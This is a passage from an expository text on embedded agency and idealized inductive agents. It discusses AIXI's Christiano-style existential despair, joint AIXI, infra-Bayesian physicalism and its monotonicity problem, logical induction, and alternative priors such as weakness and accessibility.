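The robot's arm moves when its processor sends a current down a cable. A program that simulates the whole room includes the processor, so it can calculate that current without taking the robot's decision as an input. Christiano argues in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011) that a simplicity prior would favour such a program, and that an agent like AIXI would then conclude that its decisions have no effect.

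### Two models of an output wire

Christiano imagines an approximate version of AIXI running on a computer inside an indestructible box. One wire carries data into the box and another carries the agent's output to the world outside. The agent can infer the universe's laws and starting state, which are both simple. Given those, specifying the signals on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits.

Christiano compares two hypotheses about how the agent's outputs affect its inputs:

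- **Model 1** simulates physics but sets the output wire to whatever the agent outputs. It then reads the agent's next input off the input wire.
- **Model 2** simulates physics without interfering. It ignores the agent's outputs and reads the input wire in the same way.

Both models predict perfectly, because physics puts the agent's actual output on the wire anyway. But Model 1 needs an extra instruction to find the output wire and set it at the right times. Christiano estimates that this instruction takes about 10,000 bits, which he thinks is optimistic. Model 2 therefore gets about 2^10,000 times as much weight, and no observation can change the ratio.

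We saw pairs of hypotheses like this with the lamp, but here the difference directly affects what the agent does. To choose an action, AIXI uses each model to predict what would happen if it output something else. In Model 1, a different output changes the world, while in Model 2 the future is the same whatever the agent outputs.

One commenter pointed out that Model 2 also has to locate the input wire, so only the added complexity of locating the output wire counts against Model 1. A short program might find that wire by checking which signals fit the agent's known behaviour. Christiano agreed that this would make the gap in complexity substantially smaller, but thought it would still be large enough for his argument.

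### Do the useless models cancel out?

Model 2 predicts the same reward for every action, so it adds the same amount to the expected value of each and can't affect which is highest. Several commenters concluded that the agent would act as if Model 1 were true. Christiano had already granted the first step, which is simple arithmetic. (A real computer might still get into trouble, since 2^(−10,000) is about 10^(−3,010), which ordinary arithmetic rounds to zero.)

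The conclusion doesn't follow, because many other models lie between these two in length. Christiano's deliberately silly Model 3 ignores the agent's outputs unless they include the sequence 0011011000111010100, which earns a large reward on the next step. Suppose this clause takes 50 bits. Model 3 is then 9,950 bits shorter than Model 1 and has far more influence on the agent's choice. Even if the output wire took only 200 bits to specify, Model 3 would still be 150 bits shorter than Model 1.

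The agent would therefore output the sequence to see what happens. When no reward came, it would move on to Model 4, which has a different sequence. It could never finish testing such models, because even sequences thousands of bits long have models shorter than Model 1. Christiano expects equally arbitrary behaviour, but not exactly this, since many strange models would influence the agent at once.

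Another commenter suggested that for every strange model that adds some reward after a given sequence, another subtracts the same amount, and that the two cancel if they are equally long. Christiano's essay says that everything might cancel and leave normal behaviour, but calls this outlandishly unlikely.

Christiano seems right, because approximate cancellation isn't enough. If the subtracting program is one bit longer, half the effect of the adding program remains. Even if all but a billionth of the effect cancelled, Model 3 would lose only about 30 bits of its 9,950-bit lead. AIXI's rewards also have a minimum, so an agent that expects almost no reward has much to gain from a strange model and almost nothing to lose.

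Leike and Hutter's bad reference machines show that both outcomes are possible. On one machine, no environment of similar weight offsets the hell environment, so it determines what AIXI does. On the machine that scrambles actions, the effects of different actions cancel perfectly, which leaves AIXI indifferent between them. Neither machine is a natural choice, so these results don't show what would happen on an ordinary one.

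### Actions as free inputs

Wyeth gives a different reply in a comment on the essay. AIXI's hypotheses receive the agent's actions as inputs, so they don't have to explain them. Another comment illustrates the advantage with an output wire that leads to a repeater, which sends each signal straight back. The very short program "return the last action" predicts this data, whereas a program that ignores the actions has to reproduce the agent's reasoning to do so.

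This reply works well for exact AIXI, because no program can compute its policy and so, in general, no Model 2 can reproduce it. But Christiano is concerned with an approximation running on a physical computer. A program that simulates the whole universe also simulates that computer, so it gets the agent's actions without extra code. Model 1 needs no extra code for the actions either, but it does need code for the output wire. Christiano's argument therefore still holds in the simple, deterministic universe he describes.

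It is weaker if the agent's actions involve real chance. Suppose the robot decides whether to raise its arm by tossing a coin that no law predicts, and the camera then shows the arm. Model 1 can take the result from the robot's output. Model 2 must give each result a probability of 1/2, so it loses one bit per toss. After 10,000 tosses, or about a week at one a minute, the two models are level. Model 3 loses bits at the same rate. A strange model that avoids this loss must include the output wire, which makes it longer than Model 1. The robot can therefore learn that its outputs matter by acting at random, much as it learned about the shutter.

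Christiano suggests another way an approximate agent might escape. It can easily check that its outputs match the signals on the wire, as Model 1 predicts. To check Model 2, it would have to simulate its own computation, which it can do for only a few of those signals. If it treats each unchecked signal as a possible error, Model 2 soon becomes very improbable.

Christiano doesn't think designers should rely on this, because the agent would behave well only by failing to realize something. A sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability to the claim that physics produces all its outputs, without checking them one by one. It might also be able to observe its own processor. When a commenter objected that AIXI can't model itself, Christiano replied that he can't model himself either, yet he believes that physical law produces his behaviour.

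Believing Model 1 is also unsafe, because in that model the agent's output reaches the wire whatever happens to the computer. This mistake causes the anvil problem.

### Predicting actions and observations together

Christiano's two models treat actions as inputs. The most direct way to make AIXI embedded is to treat them as data that need explaining, like everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its history is a single string of alternating actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. Solomonoff's M assigns a probability to the whole string, and the agent predicts its next percept from

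M(history, action, percept) / M(history, action).

It then chooses actions that maximize expected reward according to these predictions. Theorists had usually assumed that this simple approach fails, but Wyeth and Hutter found no solid proof that it does.

Joint AIXI reweights its hypotheses according to the action it chooses. Suppose the robot has a button that isn't connected to anything, and two hypotheses are equally probable. Under the first, the robot presses the button with probability 0.9 and the lamp is about to light. Under the second, it presses with probability 0.1 and the lamp will stay dark. Ordinary AIXI gives the lamp a 50% chance of lighting whether or not the robot presses the button. Joint AIXI gives it 90% if the robot presses and 10% if it doesn't, because pressing is evidence for the first hypothesis, so it will press the button if it wants the lamp lit.

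This is the evidential reasoning that led the two factory robots in Meulemans and colleagues' theory to cooperate, though here it looks superstitious rather than wise. It changes Christiano's problem because worlds like Model 2 now affect the decision. Different physical worlds lead the robot's processor to different outputs, so each action is evidence about which world is real.

But if the agent understands its own program well enough to be nearly certain what it will do, then to evaluate any other action it has to condition on something it considers almost impossible. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, notes that this wouldn't make the agent divide by zero, at least in the version he studies, because its prior gives every finite history nonzero probability. But the worlds consistent with that action would be unusual, such as those where the processor malfunctions at that moment,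 and predictions based on them could be as arbitrary as Model 3's. Wyeth regards what happens in such cases as an open problem.

### A simple rule that the prior can fail to learn

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a simple world where each percept copies the action before it. If the copying program takes 10 bits, ordinary AIXI's total prediction loss is at most 10 bits, whatever actions it takes. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because for some infinite sequences of actions, the total probability it assigns to the true percepts falls to zero.

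This result builds on an earlier theorem, which we discussed in the example where an adversary controlled one of the robot's cameras. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether Solomonoff induction can learn a rule that governs only part of its data. For example, there may be a simple rule for labelling pictures of letters but no simple rule for which pictures arrive. Hutter had raised the question in 2004, and experts had failed to answer it for six years.

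The adversary exploits programs that stop producing output. It picks a number n and builds a string bit by bit, using lower bounds on M that improve over time. Whenever it finds that one continuation has probability above 2^(−n), it adds the other bit. Each step uses up at least 2^(−n) of probability, so the process ends within 2^n steps, at a string whose two continuations each have probability at most 2^(−n).

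But the string itself is much more probable than its continuations. A short program can follow the same procedure, print the string, and then search forever for another bit to add. Apart from a fixed number of bits, this program only has to specify n, which takes about 9 bits for n = 20. The string therefore has a probability of at least about 2^(−9), ignoring constants, while its two continuations together have at most 2^(−19). So M assigns a probability of about 99.9% to the string ending there.

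The adversary joins such strings together for larger and larger n, and the world copies each bit. A program can also stop after the adversary's bit and before the copy, so some of the missing probability remains when the copy is due. Even after thousands of perfect copies, the predictor may not give the next one a high probability, because it gives weight to the possibility that the sequence ends there. Lattimore and colleagues note that, on the sequence they construct, the probability of the correct copy stays above some positive constant.

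Normalizing M, which means rescaling its predictions to sum to one, removes this doubt. Suppose M gives 0.2 to the correct copy, 0.001 to the wrong bit, and the remaining 0.799 to no further output. Dividing the first two by their sum, 0.201, raises the probability of the correct copy to about 0.995.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that this works for any rule that a program can apply, provided that the program always finishes and is right whenever it makes a prediction. The normalized probability of the bits it predicts tends to one, however the other bits arise. Their proof limits the total weight of programs that print a wrong bit. We can cut off each of these programs at its first violation of the rule, which then marks the end of its output. Programs whose output has a marked end have much less total weight than programs in general, and the ratio tends to zero along any infinite sequence.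 The probability of a wrong bit therefore becomes negligible compared with that of the right one. The result surprised them because it depends on normalization, unlike the other predictive results they knew of.

A normalized version of joint AIXI's predictor therefore learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as percepts keep arriving. Nobody has proved how quickly it learns. Whether it learns at all when the percepts involve chance is still an open question, as we saw with the cameras.

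The negative result may matter less than it seems to, because no program can produce the adversary's sequence. If a robot's actions come from a program and its environment is computable, the whole history is computable too, and Solomonoff's original theorem guarantees that even the unnormalized predictions converge. Only an ideal agent could produce such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI ever would. Joint AIXI picks actions to earn reward, not to confuse the predictor as the adversary does. For example, if a percept of 1 is a reward, joint AIXI does best by always choosing 1, which makes its history a string of 1s that is very easy to learn.

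Wyeth and Hutter also mention a way to restore the guarantee without normalizing. The agent would reweight each hypothesis only by how well it predicted the percepts given the actions, so pressing the unconnected button would no longer count as evidence for the hypothesis that predicted the press. Up to a constant factor, the resulting mixture gives any series of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's own mixture does.

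A reflective oracle, as in the previous section, avoids the difficulty by letting the agent's hypotheses represent its actions. Wyeth shows that with an oracle, predicting actions and percepts jointly is nearly equivalent to keeping separate beliefs about oneself and the world. Each method assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. The agent's initial view of whether it is separate from the world is therefore only a bias in its prior, which enough data can overcome.

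### When thinking changes the outcome

These agents affect the world only through their actions, but in the Heating Up game, with its heat-sensitive box of prizes, an agent also affects the world by thinking. Taking one prize earns a reward of 1, cracking the box earns 10, and overheating earns 0. To crack the box, the agent has to reverse a hash, which means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output.

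Soares points out that no pairing of an agent with one of Hutter's environments represents this game. Suppose two agents both output the code that cracks the box, but one overheated while finding it and the other stayed cool. The first should get 0 and the second 10. The environment program receives the same code from both, so it has to give both the same reward.

We could try to fix this by making heat a second output. The program could then return the right rewards, but AIXI treats every combination of outputs as available, so it would choose the code without the heat. Whether the agent can do that depends on its hardware, which Hutter's theory doesn't describe.

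Soares sees a more general problem here. Scoring an embedded agent requires saying what it could have done. AIXI can run a program on each possible series of actions. But if the agent and its world are both deterministic, the part of the world we call the agent will output only one thing, and it isn't clear what it means to ask what would happen if it output something else. With Christiano's Model 2, an agent faces a version of the same difficulty.

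Wyeth doesn't think the game is a good example. An approximation to AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware will learn their effects, just as it learns the effects of moving an arm. If the agent doesn't control them, the game is somewhat unfair, although it could still learn to predict that it will overheat. So with practice, the robot could treat "start reversing the hash" as an action and take it only if its chance of finishing in time is above 10%.

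Wyeth's answer is good if deciding to start the computation takes little thought. But the part of the robot that makes the decision also runs on a processor and gives off heat, so the answer moves the boundary between agent and world further inside the robot without removing it. Wyeth acknowledges that the details depend on where we draw that boundary. Orseau and Ring's model, which puts the agent on the world's tape, can represent the game.

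Wyeth prefers a version of the game in which heat damages the processor and makes the agent take actions it didn't intend. A simpler case, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory. Suppose a successful visit to one of these rooms is worth 10, a visit where the robot misbehaves is worth −10, and radiation makes it misbehave on 70% of visits. The average visit is then worth −4. AIXI would keep going back, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them, and each time it plans to behave properly.

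Wyeth's alternative agent plans only its next action and predicts its later ones from experience. It can learn that it tends to misbehave in that room, and stay out. But an agent that doesn't assume it controls its future actions may distrust itself without good reason. In an example that Wyeth credits to a colleague, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.6, reaching the island 1 and drowning 0. The agent jumps in only if it thinks the chance that it will choose to swim is more than 60%. If its prior for swimming is 50%, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

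AIXI would jump in and swim, because it assumes it will carry out its plans. That assumption is correct on the shore but not in the irradiated room. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with nearly correct beliefs about its own behaviour would act almost optimally, but he later found an error in the proof and doubts the theorem is true as stated.

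## Would a different starting bias do better?

Joint AIXI, Wyeth's variants and the reflective learners all give every hypothesis a weight, favour short programs, and act on the weighted average. Other theorists would change one of these steps. The proposals below replace single probabilities with sets of them, treat belief as a betting market, prefer weak hypotheses to short ones, or measure length relative to what the learner already has. (The numbers for the robot are still illustrative.)

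### Planning for the worst case

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses. Bright gives "lit" a probability of 0.9 on every frame, and Fair gives it 0.5. On even-numbered frames, the lamp is lit at random with probability 0.9. On odd frames, someone works the switch in a way that neither hypothesis describes, and the lamp is lit half the time.

Bright is right about the even frames, where it scores an average of 0.53 bits per frame better than Fair. But it scores 0.74 bits worse per odd frame, so Fair leads by about 0.21 bits per pair. After 100 pairs, the odds for Fair are over a million to one, and the robot is sure that the even frames are coin tosses. Vanessa Kosoy described this kind of failure to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If no hypothesis fits the odd bits, a Bayesian learner may never learn the truth about the even ones, however regular they are.

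Solomonoff's pool contains the missing hypothesis, which gives a probability of 0.9 on even frames and 0.5 on odd ones. But the odd frames could follow a process that no program computes. As we saw with the prediction of selected bits, nobody has shown that his learner then picks up a probabilistic rule for the even frames.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to be partial. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which even frames are lit with probability 0.9 and odd frames do anything at all. Uncertainty about which member of the set is correct is called Knightian uncertainty, and the agent doesn't put probabilities on it. It judges each policy by

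value(policy) = the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set,

and chooses the policy with the highest value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recommends this rule for agents whose models may be wrong or whose environment may respond to their policy.

Suppose the robot can bet on any frame, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Betting on "lit" in even frames has an expected gain of 0.8 under every distribution in the set. No bet on an odd frame guarantees a positive expected gain, so the robot does not bet on those frames. The guarantee on even frames requires only that the true process is in the set, which is a much weaker assumption than realizability. Kosoy points out that averaging over the set would lose this advantage, because the average is a single distribution.

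This approach helps with the glare shutter. The robot can adopt a hypothesis that leaves open what the lamp does in blank frames, which puts the lamp's overall rate between 5% and 55%. If it plans for 55%, it replaces its 1,000-hour bulb after about 1,800 hours, shortly before the bulb would fail. A robot that believes Unlinked waits far too long. But planning for 55% would waste bulbs in a room where the true rate was 5%, because the robot would throw them away after they had burned for only 90 hours.

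It also helps with the contrary device, which reads the robot's forecast and does the opposite. The robot can't simulate a device that depends on the robot's own reasoning, but it doesn't have to, because the hypothesis "anything can happen" covers whatever the device does. If the device interfered only on odd frames, the robot could still learn the rule for the even ones. One of Kosoy's main reasons for the theory is that environments can contain predictors of the agent.

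Someone still has to decide which sets the agent takes seriously. Kosoy recommends a simplicity prior over sets, which again favors short descriptions. One way to build it is to use Solomonoff's construction with programs that can consult an unspecified source of answers, which supplies the Knightian uncertainty. Unlinked is short, so it gets substantial weight, and the data still can't refute it. The partial hypothesis may well be shorter, since it doesn't have to specify what happens behind the shutter, but that depends on the language.

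Pessimism can also be a mistake. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* observes that random changes to a city or a human body nearly always make it worse, so in most places it is sensible to expect the worst from what one doesn't know. But random changes can help when a situation is already worse than random. On a test with five options per question, guessing scores 20% on average, so a student whose method always picks a wrong answer would gain from changing a few answers at random. The commenter thinks an agent that always expects disruption to do harm would have exactly the wrong instincts in a place designed to be terrible.

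### Which computations does the room run?

An infra-Bayesian agent can still be Cartesian. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, extends the theory to an agent inside its world, partly to handle cases like a towel thrown over a camera. To a Cartesian learner, "every pixel is black" is a very short condition, so a law saying that physics changes whenever every pixel is black needs only a few extra bits, as Freeze and Vanish did. In terms of particles, however, one particular camera recording black is a complicated event. If describing it takes 300 bits, the odds against Freeze rise from 256:1 to about 10^90:1.

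Kosoy and Appel argue that a few hundred bits can matter to practical learners. A thousand extra bits add at most a thousand bits to the loss of Solomonoff's learner, but practical learners can lose much more. If an agent has to guess a password to earn a reward, each additional decimal digit adds only about 3.3 bits to the description of its world but makes the search ten times as long.

A hypothesis in their theory is a joint belief about the physical history of the universe, φ, and a list, γ, of what every program outputs, including programs that nobody has run. One list might have 7 × 9 = 63 and another 7 × 9 = 16, and the agent can be uncertain which is correct. The hypothesis doesn't refer to a camera or an observer.

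The agent then has to work out which programs the universe runs. Kosoy's test is whether the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. If it would look the same, the universe needn't be running the program. Kosoy and Appel turn this test into an operation called the bridge transform, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* restates it in fairly readable notation. Let Ξ be the set of allowed beliefs about γ and φ, and let α be the set of lists that the physical history leaves possible. A weighting ω of triples (γ, α, φ), whose total may fall short of one, belongs to the transform of Ξ if

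1. ω gives weight only to triples in which γ is in α, and
2. for every function s from lists to lists, pr χ (s × id) ω is in Ξ.

To apply the second condition, we replace every γ with s(γ), delete the triples whose new list isn't in α (this is χ), and then ignore α (this is pr). The result must be a belief that Ξ already allowed. So if the physics leaves a program's output open, we must be able to change that output without disturbing the physics.

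For example, suppose the robot's own code can output either "push" or "wait" on the input "something has just covered the lens". A hypothesis about the room gives a 90% chance that the lens will be clear a moment later if the output is "push", and 20% if it is "wait". These chances limit the weight ω can put on the code not running, in which case α contains both outputs. If the output is "push" and s leaves it unchanged, condition 2 allows a weight of at most 0.9 for a clear lens and 0.1 for a covered one. If s changes every output to "wait", the limits are 0.2 and 0.8. Both sets of limits apply, so the weight is at most 0.2 for a clear lens plus 0.1 for a covered one, or 0.3 in total. The room therefore runs the code on this input with a probability of at least 70%.

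This is how the agent finds itself. If the room runs the robot's code on the input "covered lens", then the hypothesis predicts that the robot will experience a covered lens, which the robot can check against its data. Kosoy and Appel claim that this removes the need for bridge rules. It also removes the need for an address that picks out one robot among many, because the number of copies doesn't matter. Kosoy argues that the number isn't well defined, since a computer that does every step twice as a safeguard might count as one copy or two. Simulators who relied on a short address, as in the malign prior argument, should lose that advantage.

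The robot does need to know its own code and trust its hardware. Kosoy and Appel hold an agent responsible for its action on a given history only if the history really happened and the computer works correctly, because they think learning requires an agent to trust its memory. A robot with a magnet near its processor can't be sure that its computer works correctly. The theory doesn't help separate Linked from Unlinked, since both describe rooms that obey ordinary physics. It is also unfinished, since in the original paper Kosoy and Appel prove results only for finite sets of programs and states and have no theorem yet about how fast such an agent learns.

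One proposal is to keep the simplicity prior but apply it to descriptions of the universe instead of one agent's data, on the grounds that physicists use Occam's razor this way.

### An agent that can't object to anything

In the example, 70% is a lower limit because the bridge transform can establish that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel defend this by pointing out that a closer look at the world might always reveal a small feature that depends on another computation.

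An agent that plans for the worst acts as if more computation were never bad, which is called the monotonicity principle. If it dislikes a computation, the worst case is that the universe is already running it, so the agent loses nothing by running it again. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* gives a repugnant example. Someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years. The agent accepts because it assumes that unobserved places, such as the insides of quarks, already contain countless copies of this torture, so one more makes almost no difference. It doesn't assume that they contain copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good news. The example depends on the assumption that an exact copy of an experience matters less than the original. Physicalism includes a strong version of this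 assumption, because it ignores the number of copies.

Under the principle, a selfish agent considers death the worst possible outcome and always welcomes an extra copy of itself, but the agents that Martin and colleagues studied sought death when all their rewards were negative.

Kosoy and Appel agree that preferences that break the principle seem coherent, and that humans arguably have them. They find it most plausible that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists, so we may need a separate theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. They also consider that the formalism may be wrong, or that an agent might rank dying above the worst outcome because it has never died before and so can never be certain death is final. They rank accepting the consequences last. A defender of the theory, commenting on the torture example, adds that the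 principle follows only if anything at all might be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because the mathematics then behaves well when a hypothesis becomes more detailed. Nobody knows whether learning requires the assumption.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* drops the assumption. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts from the weightings that count the fewest computations as running, so in our example it would count the robot's code as idle with the full 30% probability. This lets an agent prefer that some computations not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar step and expected it to damage learning, because adding physical detail to a hypothesis would no longer reliably make its conclusions more precise. Keeping the assumption leaves a clear defect in the agent's values, which seems worse than an unproven harm to learning.

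### A market in unfinished computations

Physicalism requires beliefs about programs that the agent hasn't run. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a way to form such beliefs in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat a probability as a market price. A share in "this program outputs 1" pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the share's current price is the probability the reasoner assigns to that statement.

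A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares as prices change. It exploits the market if, across all outcomes the reasoner hasn't yet ruled out by proof, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit, where "efficiently" means the running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

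Suppose the robot considers a new program each day that would take years to run, and 90% of these programs output 1, with no pattern in which ones do that a fast trader could detect. If the price stayed at 50 cents, a trader who bought one share a day would make 40 cents a share on average. A logical inductor's prices therefore have to approach 90 cents, usually long before the programs finish.

The criterion also gives a sensible answer about the contrary device. If the price of "lit" stayed above 51 cents, the lamp would stay dark and sellers would profit. If it stayed below 49 cents, the lamp would stay lit and buyers would profit. So the price settles towards 50 cents. It can still move back and forth across 50 cents, but traders can't profit from these ever smaller differences because their orders must vary continuously with the price. A reflective oracle reached the same answer by tossing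 a coin. Unlike the oracle, Garrabrant and colleagues' method can run on a computer, though extremely slowly.

Logical induction doesn't solve the problem of embedding, partly because it is so slow. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* notes that it takes longer to run than the strategies it competes with, just as Solomonoff's learner is uncomputable while its hypotheses are computable. Any agent we can build is one of the competitors, so the commenter doubts that the ideal explains why one practical method beats another. For example, a good chess player doesn't approximate the rule "consult every possible player and weight them by past performance". Another commenter replied that searching every line of play to the end is also impossible, yet searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works decently. The analogy gives some reason to study ideals, but it doesn't show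 that a cut-down logical inductor would work well.

The guarantee also concerns the long run, and it gives no useful limit on how long the prices take to become reasonable. It assumes a reliable record of what the reasoner has proved, and it covers beliefs rather than actions. Bets on whether the lamp vanished behind the coat never pay out, because nobody can ever prove or refute that claim. For such claims, the criterion keeps the price from settling at 0 or 1 but does not otherwise constrain it.

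A ranking by simplicity again fills the gap. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm lists the traders and gives the k-th one a weight proportional to 2^(−k). If the list runs from short programs to long ones, short strategies have the most influence at first. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, for a sequence of bits about which nothing is provable, the final prices give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's M gives it.

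### Weak hypotheses instead of short ones

Michael Timothy Bennett would drop description length altogether. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) argues that on a finite class of hypotheses, any prior that gives every hypothesis nonzero weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code.

A standard construction from coding theory shows why. Take any such prior and give each hypothesis of probability p a codeword of log2(1/p) bits, rounded up to a whole number. The weights 2^(−length) add up to at most one, so there is a code with these lengths in which no codeword begins with another. Rounding up adds less than one bit, so each weight lies between p/2 and p. Suppose the robot gives Vanish a probability of 0.6, Freeze 0.3 and Continue 0.1. The lengths are 1, 2 and 4 bits, and the codewords could be 0, 10 and 1100. Vanish has the shortest codeword, so a robot that favours it is following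 Occam's razor in this code.

The choice of language can reverse a preference between two hypotheses. Bennett's broader claim implies that "prefer the shorter hypothesis" excludes no prior until someone fixes the code. The usual defence is that codes agree up to a constant and that some reference machine is natural. An earlier version of *The Wrong Razor* (2026) argues in reply that the ranking of policies for an agent that acts would still depend on the machine, as in Leike and Hutter's hell environment.

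Bennett instead proposes choosing the weakest correct hypothesis, the one that leaves open the most further commitments. Suppose the robot could face eight further demands. Policies A and B both handle today's tasks, but A is compatible with six of the eight demands and B with three. If every demand is equally likely, A has a 75% chance of meeting the next one and B has 37.5%. If two different demands arrive, A has a 54% chance of meeting both and B has 11%. The length of each policy's description is irrelevant. *The Wrong Razor* claims that choosing the weakest correct hypothesis is optimal whenever the unseen demands are exchangeable, meaning that swapping one for another doesn't change the probabilities.

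This argument depends heavily on exchangeability. If the three demands that B can meet make up 90% of those that arise, B is the better policy, and the robot could know this only from knowledge of the world. The contrary device violates exchangeability by design, because it chooses its demand after reading the robot's forecast. The robot also needs a list of possible demands before it can count them. Renaming the items on the list doesn't change a policy's weakness, but splitting one demand into ten could change which policy ranks higher. For continuous cases, Bennett uses a measure of size that stays the same under a change of variables, but someone has to choose the measure, much as someone has to choose a prior.

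When the coat blocks the robot's view of the lamp, the razor seems to favour policies that work whether or not the lamp is lit, such as keeping a spare bulb. This is prudent, but it gives the robot no reason to believe that the lamp is still alternating. The data fit both "the lamp always alternates" and the weaker claim "the lamp alternates whenever I can see it".

Short descriptions are a symptom of weak constraints. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) explains that with a finite vocabulary, accurate prediction requires simpler forms to express weaker constraints, which apply more widely. A robot whose few short words stood for very specific situations would need long sentences for nearly everything else. On this view, Occam's razor works when an agent's language already suits its world, and its success comes from weakness rather than simplicity.

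### Methods within reach

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) accept that any prior is a simplicity prior for some code. As noted earlier, a learner who gives every continuation the same weight learns nothing, and they argue that the same holds for evolution. If every possible rule for answering a series of questions is equally common in a population, the creatures that survive the first three questions do no better than chance on the fourth. Natural selection therefore can't supply the first bias.

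Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring methods that are accessible to the learner. Information is more accessible the shorter the instruction needed to retrieve it, given everything the learner already has. *Hamlet* takes well over a hundred thousand characters to write out, but someone with a copy on the shelf needs only "text of *Hamlet*". They put all the learner's existing information on a tape, q, and write M^q for the version of Solomonoff's M whose programs can read that tape.

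They then compare this learner with any other predictor, whose code is p. On every sequence of data x,

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ (information that p contains about x beyond what is in q) + a constant.

Suppose a rival program contains a list of the robot's next 1,000 readings, which nothing in q helps to predict. It can beat the robot by about 1,000 bits, but nobody could have written it except by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers. The bound doesn't require the data to come from a computable process, so it still holds for the contrary device. The robot loses at least a bit per frame against that device, and so does any rival that forecasts without advance information about the lamp.

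The idea suits an embedded agent in one respect, because q can include the agent's own code, which a hypothesis can then refer to in a few bits. If q includes records of other glare shutters, they can also make Linked the shorter account, as the robot's own experience of them did earlier. But the theorem covers only predictions of readings, so it places no limit on errors about a lamp the robot never sees. M^q is also uncomputable, so a robot can't run or contain it.

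Of all these proposals, this one stays closest to Solomonoff, since it defines accessible methods as those with short programs given the library. Ebtekar and colleagues think the library settles which language to use, because any better language the learner has will be on the tape. But if q contains both the language that favoured Steady and the one that favoured Switch, and pointing to either takes 5 bits, then each hypothesis takes 8 bits in the language that suits it, and the robot has no preference between them. It will expect a lamp that has been dark for ten frames to stay dark only if its library already contains something more that favours Steady.
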